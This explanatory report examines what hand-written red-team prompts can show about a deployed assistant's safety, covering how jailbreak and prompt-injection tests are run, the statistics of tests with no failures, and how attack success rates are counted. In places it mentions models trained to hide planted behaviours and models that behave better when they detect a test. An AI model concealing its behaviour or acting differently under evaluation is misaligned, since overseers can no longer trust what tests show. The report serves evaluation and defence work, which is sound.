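# What Hand-Written Adversarial Prompts Can and Cannot Show About the Safety of a Deployed AI Assistant

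## What adversarial prompt testing is and what it is used to claim

Adversarial prompt testing means sending an AI assistant messages designed to make it misbehave, and recording whether it does. Developers usually call this red-teaming, a wider term for testing any system by trying to make it fail, as an opponent would. A hand-written attack is a prompt or conversation that a person writes for this purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run such tests before they release a model, fix failures they find, and describe results in a public document called a system card or model card. They also cite those results as grounds for release.

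### The parts of an assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and several components around it. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer, or a business renting the model, places ahead of the user's messages. Filters, which engineers often call classifiers, scan the user's messages and the model's replies and can block either. Users reach the assistant through an interface, which may be a chat window, a phone app, or a connection through which another company's software sends requests. Many interfaces now let the model browse the web, run code or send email, so a failure can involve what the model does as well as what it writes.

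Developers train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, computer break-ins, fraud or planning violence. The boundary is hard to draw, because a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw. Developers therefore measure needless refusals along with harmful answers.

A safeguard is any measure that prevents harmful output, and refusal training is one example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several others for the model, which the company released in September 2026. Some classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause a reply partway through. A fast filter passes conversations on sensitive topics to a second model trained to judge them. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that show a worrying pattern of behaviour. Google (2026) likewise lists safety filters and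 "conditional system instructions" among the protections it places outside the model.

A test result therefore applies only to the particular combination of components that was tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An attack that works on Mythos may fail on Fable, and a tester who attacks the bare model learns nothing about the filters. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak evaluations of Astra without the safeguards that protect the public product, and ran other exercises with them in place.

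### How a manual exercise runs

Attackers come at an assistant from two directions. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the assistant should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, in order to turn it against its user's wishes. (OpenAI also applies the second term to users who try to override a developer's instructions, and calls that the direct kind.)

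The organisers of an exercise begin with a threat model, a statement of which attackers, harms and circumstances the test should represent. This determines, among other things, what counts as a failure. For biology, at the capability level OpenAI calls High, the company's threat model centres on a novice pursuing a known pathogen. OpenAI supposes that such a person would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence than about sustained help. A team concerned with an expert who lacks one fact would treat that single answer as serious.

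In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that human testing teams were either specialists handpicked from fields such as law, healthcare or national security, or crowds recruited through online work platforms or at live events. Specialists had fewer limits on their time and sometimes tested a version of the model without its guardrails. Crowds had limited time and tended to pursue harmful output that was easy to elicit, so harms that take patience to elicit could go untested.

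The organisers also decide how much the testers may see. Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra could learn which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, information that ordinary users do not get.

A tester then sends a message, reads the reply and changes the wording or the whole approach, while the organisers keep the transcript. A judge, who may be the tester, a second person or another model, decides whether any response was harmful. Engineers use the harmful transcripts to repair the system, for instance by training the model on them or adding a filter, and should then run the old attacks again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks each finding and verifies that the fix causes no new problems.

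### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from military games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, and during the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems to find weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues, who trace this history, think AI companies have kept only the narrower part of the practice. The older red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI red teams mostly probe a model that already exists.

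*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes an early large exercise that Anthropic ran in 2022. Anthropic hired crowdworkers to talk with its language models and try to draw out offensive or otherwise harmful responses. Researchers compared four types of model: a plain language model; one with a prompt that steered its behaviour; one that generated several candidate replies and kept the less harmful ones (rejection sampling); and one trained towards replies that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each type came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks and rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4.

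The main finding was that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed little change. The two methods that used red-teaming data also produced less harmful output than the two that did not. The models were far weaker than today's. The study compared training methods against one pool of attackers, so it does not estimate how often an ordinary user would have received a harmful reply. The attackers were also crowdworkers in a hurry, who are a poor substitute for a determined expert.

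The study does illustrate an advantage of human testers, who can notice an odd reply and follow it up, whereas a fixed list of prompts covers only the failures that somebody thought of beforehand. Anthropic's researchers later read the attacks and labelled clusters of them by theme, such as identity theft, animal abuse and misinformation. By the attackers' own ratings, attempts to elicit misinformation were more successful than attempts concerning digital piracy. A developer could use results like these to decide which failures to fix first.

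Each finding also comes with a transcript, so engineers can reproduce the failure and fix it. They can do the same with failures found after release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a jailbreak technique then prompted the US government to impose export controls. The model returned with a new filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That figure covers only this technique and doesn't show how well the filter will block new ones.

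### A practice without agreed rules

Feffer and colleagues surveyed the research literature and studied public reports of six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude. They found no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or the criteria for success. Some organisations ran a single round and others ran many. Most looked for harmful behaviour in general rather than a specific risk. Specific examples of what the testers elicited were public in only half of the cases.

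President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition does not specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming is a useful heading for many kinds of evaluation, and that companies may do more in private than they disclose. But they objected to using it as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns. They thought this "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without offering a concrete solution. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk would be acceptable and whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary.

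Majumdar and colleagues repeated the finding about missing consensus in 2025, but they cite Feffer and colleagues for it, so theirs is not independent confirmation. The developers' own documents from 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI now describes what access its outside testers had and how it decided whether a jailbreak was severe, which is much more than Feffer and colleagues could find for most of their cases, though the criteria are still OpenAI's own. In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from early 2026, Google DeepMind gives safety scores as percentage changes in performance and notes that they come from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". The two companies' results can't be compared. Disclosure has improved, at least at OpenAI, but these companies still share no common standard.

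### Four claims that readers run together

People use red-teaming results to support four different claims: that a failure exists, that testers found no failure after a stated amount of effort, that the harm rate is below a stated number, and that the deployed product is safe. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains wording close to each.

One transcript is enough to prove that a failure exists, without any statistics. For example, OpenAI reports that its automated search for new techniques "identified additional jailbreaks that elicited exploit-development assistance", meaning help with code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and that it then added mitigations. This finding applies only to the version that OpenAI attacked.

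A report that testers found nothing is harder to interpret, because its significance depends on how hard they looked and what would have counted. Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra's safeguards using human expertise and automated methods, and OpenAI states that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI also considered how much the attack reduced the model's competence at the task. An attack that worked on only one request, or left the model too impaired to be useful, might not have counted. OpenAI gives a partial figure for its own automated search, an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, but its account of the four organisations gives neither hours nor a number of attempts. OpenAI also thinks that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests,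 probably exist for any model of this kind, so it does not take the result to mean that there is nothing to find.

The same card also reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent the safeguarded model requests that it should refuse, and the system refused 82.9% of them. This result and the red-teaming organisations' result can both be true because they measure different things. SecureBio counted requests that received a substantive answer, and such answers vary in how dangerous they are, while the red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks that met OpenAI's test of severity.

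A harm rate is the probability that one trial of a stated kind produces a harmful response, so a claim about it is meaningless until someone defines the trial. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection through outside material, Astra resisted the attack in 99.79% of single queries on average. Gray Swan, a company that builds adversarial tests, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The two tests used different attacks and units, and neither number predicts what users will encounter. The share of harmful responses measured in a test is also not an upper limit on the harm rate. To say that the rate is below some number, a developer needs to know how many trials there were and how the testers chose them.

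Comparisons between models are weaker still. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This ranks the two models but does not give an upper limit on either one's harm rate.

Calling the deployed product safe is a claim about the model, its safeguards and its interfaces together, including when they are used by people whom no tester imitated. The closest OpenAI comes to this claim is saying that its leadership determined the safeguards to be "sufficient for Astra's public launch" after an internal report, of which it has published a summary. Red-teaming was one input to that decision. OpenAI cautions, about a different set of tests on whether Astra obeys restrictions, that observing no failures "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings", and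 the same caution applies to tests for jailbreaks.

Anthropic's step from test results to verdict has also drawn criticism. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that assessments of the risk categories in Anthropic's safety policy "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes", and asked what higher score would have crossed the company's next threshold for biological threats. Mowshowitz considered most of the resulting decisions good, and the criticism concerned how Anthropic judges a model's dangerous abilities, which is separate from how well its filters hold. It also applies to red-teaming. If a developer never states what result would have stopped the release, readers get a test result and a verdict without the argument connecting them, which engineers would call a safety case.

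## What a test with no failures shows: the statistics

### From a clean result to an upper limit

Suppose that testers send an assistant n prompts and the judge finds no harmful response. Assume that each prompt has the same probability p, called the harm rate, of producing a harmful response, independently of the others. One prompt passes without harm with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. An assistant with a harm rate of 1% would therefore pass a 100-prompt test with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

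After a test with no failures, a tester can calculate which failure rates would have made that result surprising, which by convention means it had less than a 5% chance of happening. If p is the failure rate, setting the chance of no failures in n trials, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n × p is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure.

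Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to tests of language models. AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system answers none of them harmfully, the exact upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. At that rate, one million independent conversations a day would contain about 5,700 failures. A system that never fails would produce the same test result.

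The 95% confidence level means that a system with a harm rate above 0.57% would pass this test with no failures less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, which would depend on what one believed before the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. Its formula gives an upper limit of 0.71% for 520 trials with no failures.

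Some statisticians dislike these limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is already known about the rate, and updating it with the data. It warns that a cautious 95% limit can backfire when used in a further calculation. The figure of 5,700 failures comes from such a calculation, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. But the choice of prior matters a great deal when the data contain no failures. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance, the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, lead to expected totals of about 1,900 and 960 failures per million conversations after the same clean test. A developer could build a better prior from its previous model's record, but would then have to defend the assumption that the new model resembles the old one.

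### How far a clean result should change belief

Kaur's main analysis, from July 2026, deals with a different quantity, which is how far a clean result should shift someone's belief about a system. It sets up two rival hypotheses. Under the worse one the system has harm rate p, and under the better one it has half that rate. (Kaur picks a half because a 50% reduction is, on this account, what safety reports most often claim.) Each hypothesis gives some probability of a clean result. Dividing the probability under the worse hypothesis by the probability under the better one gives the likelihood ratio:

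[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The odds on the worse hypothesis after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the better hypothesis.

Suppose a system fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and both rates are considered equally likely before testing. On a test of 520 prompts, the system would have no failures 0.5% of the time at the higher rate and 7.4% of the time at the lower rate, a ratio of about 0.07. A clean result would therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. Clean results are weaker evidence when harm is rarer, because the worse system would probably have passed too.

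Kaur also uses a simpler standard that involves only one system. False certification happens when a system with harm rate p produces a clean result, and a test is adequate if the chance of this is below 5%. At a harm rate of 1%, a test needs 299 prompts. At 0.1%, it needs 2,995, but the largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review has only 2,100. The table gives Kaur's figures for four harm rates.

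| Harm rate (p) | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

How far the odds must shift depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall a hundredfold before release makes sense. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 prompts without a failure at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

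Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a rough practical limit. With that many trials, a test with no failures can't halve the odds once the harm rate drops below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. The true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured, so the paper doesn't claim that any particular model helps with, say, biological weapons that rarely. If a model does help that rarely, a longer list of prompts won't settle the question, and the developer will need another kind of evidence.

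The argument can look circular, because it takes as input the harm rate that the tester wanted to find out. Kaur takes the rates from published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". It is safer to read the table as a set of conditional statements. A developer can decide in advance which harm rate would be intolerable, then look up how many clean trials would make that rate implausible.

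Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. A test can therefore be large enough to put a useful limit on a new model's harm rate but too small to support a claim that the model is more robust than the last one.

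Kaur then compares a clean result with a test in which exactly one response was harmful. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the worse hypothesis has a harm rate of 0.133%. Below that rate, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 0.1%, for example, one failure multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by 1.54, whereas a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. Above 0.133%, the clean result is stronger evidence. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

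This adds less to the value of a clean result than it seems to. If the harm rate is 1% under the worse hypothesis, 520 prompts should produce about five failures under that hypothesis and between two and three under the better one. A single failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, so it too is evidence for the better system. Kaur notes that this is true at any rate above about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, both results favor the better system, and the clean result favors it slightly more.

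### Why a hundred prompts may count as one

All of these figures depend on the trials being independent, but few testers write 520 unrelated prompts. They usually start from fewer ideas and vary the wording. A system that resists one version of a prompt will probably resist the others, so the later versions add little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a family are correlated, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a related correction for tests of language models, which ranges from counting every question in full to counting a whole family as a single observation.

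*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models, five times each, and collected 2,400 answers. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. The correlation was much higher, close to 0.9, in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance in which about 45 questions came from each underlying rule. The whole question set was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. Neither study concerns safety, so the figures for a set of jailbreak prompts could be better or worse.

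Kaur finds that even a weak correlation of 0.1 within families of 25 prompts gives a design effect of 3.4. The 520 prompts would then count as only about 153 independent prompts, and the rule of three would put the upper limit near 2% instead of 0.57%. This correction is rough. Kaur recommends reporting the exact limit next to one from a statistical model that represents the families directly. Simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) support that advice. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

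When no response fails, the test contains almost no information about how strongly outcomes within a family are correlated. Miller's correction would return a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Testers have to take the correlation from an earlier test that produced failures, or assume a cautious value.

Probes depend on each other most when a skilled attacker chooses them. If an expert sends a hundred probes, basing each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repeat requires a new operator or a new random seed, with nothing carried over. Kaur considers miscounting these trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

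If a hundred independent prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3%. If a single campaign finds no failures, the upper limit on the rate of successful campaigns is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Four private organisations found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. If each had run one campaign, and the four campaigns were comparable, the upper limit on the rate of successful campaigns would be 53%.

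### Telling unsafe systems from safe ones

A single campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of prompts. How much it provides depends on how often the same team, working in the same way, succeeds against unsafe systems and how often it succeeds against acceptably safe ones.

Suppose that a team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe systems and 10% of its campaigns against safe ones. A safe system is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one (90% versus 10%) to get through a campaign without a failure, so a campaign that finds no failures divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%.

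Suppose instead that the team succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe systems and 85% of campaigns against safe ones. This could happen if it counts minor rule-breaking that almost any assistant will produce under enough pressure. A clean campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.5. Five independent clean campaigns divide them by 7.6, still less than the single clean campaign did in the previous example. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both examples, so readers can't judge from that rate alone how much a clean result should lower the odds. Kaur chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them.

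To measure such rates, testers need systems they already know to be safe or unsafe. A positive control is a model known to be unsafe, which a team can use to test how often its methods work. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them. The success rate against safe systems is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptably safe. If testers can only put an upper bound on this rate, they can use that bound to calculate a cautious figure for the strength of their evidence.

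Tests can often miss a fault even when it has been planted as a positive control. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An automated investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best of the additional tools raised this to 58%.

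These rates imply that a run that finds nothing would be weak evidence against a hidden flaw. Even if the investigator recognised every right guess it made and never raised a false alarm, such a run would multiply the odds of a hidden flaw by 0.645 with ordinary chat and by 0.42 with the best tool.

Running the investigator again may not help much, because repeated runs miss the same things and so aren't independent trials of a system with an unknown flaw. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models trained on example conversations. A positive control is therefore informative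 only to the extent that its planted flaw resembles the flaws the developer is worried about. Kaur adds that a model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case the control makes the testers look more effective than they are against the real target.

### From test prompts to users and attackers

One harmful transcript proves that a system can fail, once testers have reproduced it and checked that the reply wasn't mislabelled. A test with no failures can't prove that the system will never fail, because a system that fails very rarely would probably also have passed.

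Whether a system can do something and how often it does so are different questions, and Kaur warns against mixing them when comparing failures with clean results. Mixing them makes a failure look about eighteen times as informative as a clean result. If both are treated as evidence about the harm rate, a failure is 1.7 times as informative, given 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%.

An upper limit on the harm rate applies only to prompts chosen in the same way as the test prompts. If an assistant fails on every request in one language, a test with no prompts in that language can find no failures however long it is, while people who write in that language get a harmful response every time. If most of the product's users write in that language, most of its conversations will contain a harmful response. Kaur proves more generally that without an assumption linking test prompts to real requests,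 a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

The estimate of 5,700 failures a day relied on a poor assumption of this kind. Most people never ask an assistant for anything like the requests in AdvBench, so the true number could be far lower. Determined attackers, however, send prompts that AdvBench doesn't contain. Researchers can measure how much test prompts differ from ordinary traffic, but they still need an argument about how the assistant behaves on prompts unlike the ones they tested.

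Attackers also care about how reliably a particular request produces a harmful answer, which the average harm rate doesn't show. Two systems can both have an average harm rate of 0.1% over a huge pool of possible requests. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering harmfully each time, whatever the request. The other always gives a harmful answer to one request in every thousand and always refuses the rest. If testers draw 520 requests at random and take one response to each, both systems have a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses. Users who ask at random also face the same risk from both. But an attacker who finds a request that the second system always answers can use it every time and share it with others.

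Real models mix these two patterns. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. When they took one answer per request, with the model choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are far weaker than current commercial assistants, so the percentages don't apply to those assistants, but the experiment shows that one safe answer to a request is weak evidence that a model will always answer it safely.

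Wording also changed the harm rate, often by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request that were not designed to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the harm rate was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. An attacker who keeps searching for the worst wording is more likely to find it than an ordinary user.

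### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If direct testing can't reach rare failures, testers can extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a query that produced no harm in a test still has some probability of producing it. They call this the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries the system will receive. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer.

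The method estimates the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test, converts it to a score, −log(−log p), and keeps only the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the top scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

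They tested this method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That might be accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to certify that a harm rate is below a particular number.

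Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. The furthest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, and nobody checked them against the billions of queries that a popular assistant receives. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt, so their forecasts account for a larger number of queries but not for new kinds.

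Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They could then predict the worst case among held-out paraphrases, although these came from the same collection and so were not a severe test. The method requires the model's weights (the numbers that define the model), so developers can use it on their own products but most outside testers cannot.

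In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast how often attacks succeed when an attacker keeps trying. They assume that the probability of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found that rankings based on one attempt can mislead, since an attack that was weaker on the first try overtook its rival by the fifteenth. The fitted curve describes only the chosen set of requests, and they caution that it may change with a different set.

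Extending a line fitted to early results is less reliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain that the points on such a curve come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated. The early part of the curve can also follow a pattern that fades later. Kazdan and colleagues' alternative resembles the model of Feng and colleagues. It assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with a fixed chance of success, which excludes an attacker who learns from refusals. Even without such attackers, the shape of the curve is in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that its steepness drifts as attempts accumulate, which would make forecasts that assume a fixed steepness less accurate the further they extend.

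Nazeri and colleagues object that forecasts of this kind come without guarantees. Their own method searches the tree of possible replies to a single prompt for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a proven lower limit on the harm rate for that prompt, even if ordinary sampling has found no harmful replies. The method can therefore show that a clean result is misleading, but it can't certify safety, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

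The limits and the forecasts also depend on the judge. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines what the testers count, so a judge who flags borderline replies raises the measured harm rate and can make a rare category frequent enough to test. A judge who overlooks harm has the opposite effect. If the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the upper limit after 520 prompts with no flagged responses is about 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

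## How a successful attack is counted

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful response. The rate depends on what counts as harm, who or what judges the responses, how many attempts the attacker gets, the model's sampling settings, and whether the testers count responses, requests or conversations. Teams that choose differently can report very different rates for the same system, and even for the same transcripts.

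### Six rates from the same conversations

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran a small pilot in which a model attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker had one conversation with each assistant for each of five harmful objectives. Each conversation could last up to ten turns and ended early if the attack succeeded. The same three assistants also scored every reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 3 meant relevant information without actionable detail, and a 4 meant actionable detail. An attack counted as successful if the median of the three scores for a reply reached 4.

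By that rule the success rate was 26.7%. The published scores also yield the other rates in this table.

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A turn scoring 4 or 5 | 4 of 112 turns | 3.6% |
| A turn scoring 3 or more | 14 of 112 turns | 12.5% |
| A first turn scoring 4 or 5 | 3 of 15 conversations | 20.0% |
| A conversation with any turn scoring 5 | 3 of 15 conversations | 20.0% |
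| A conversation with any turn scoring 4 or 5 | 4 of 15 conversations | 26.7% |
| A conversation with any turn scoring 3 or more | 8 of 15 conversations | 53.3% |

The rates of 3.6% and 26.7% are calculated from the same four successes. The rate per turn also depends on the decision to stop after a success, which left only five turns in the four successful conversations combined. Three other turns are missing because the attacking model refused to write an attack. All three were in conversations with Gemini, which therefore faced slightly less pressure than the other two assistants.

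Pairs of judges gave the same score on only 41% to 60% of turns. Most of the disagreement was over whether to give a refusal a 1 or a 2, which doesn't change any rate in the table, and every judge gave all four successes at least a 4. The low agreement therefore undermines the headline rate less than it might appear to, though it would matter more in a study that compared average scores.

Graded scoring preserves information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. An assistant that always refuses and one whose answers repeatedly reach a 3 both have a success rate of zero, though an attacker may be able to build on the second one's answers. But the pilot ran only one conversation per objective, which is too few to rank the three assistants by either method.

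### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack on a given request succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds 39.5% of the time. A tester can therefore report a success rate of 1% or 39.5% for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether the tester counts single attempts or sets of 50.

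The formula applies to a single request, and putting an average success rate into it overstates the result of repeated attempts unless every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose the attack has a 10% chance per attempt on one request in ten and no chance on the others. The average is again 1%, but after 50 attempts on each request the attacker has succeeded on just under 10% of them, because the attack never works on the other 90%.

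Feng and colleagues' forecasts assume that vulnerability varies between requests according to a beta distribution. From this they derive that, after a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed should shrink in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are almost invulnerable. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. An attack that is weaker on the first attempt can overtake another later because the two can have different values of α.

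The number of attempts counted, k, should depend on the threat model. The success rate for a single attempt is appropriate for a user who asks once and gives up, but an attacker with an automated script and an account that the developer doesn't ban could make thousands of attempts, so k should be that large. Counting the best of k attempts assumes that the attacker can recognise the harmful answer among the k responses, which may be hard for a novice asking about biology.

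### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. A threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and access they have. Two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

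They explain the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three years, nobody can conclude that the new drug is better. A larger trial or a narrower confidence interval wouldn't help.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established attack called GCG. But their attack drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings and counted as a success if the best of the 392 responses succeeded, while GCG got one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap between 89% and 31% does not show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using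 the different versions of the attack it generates as it runs.

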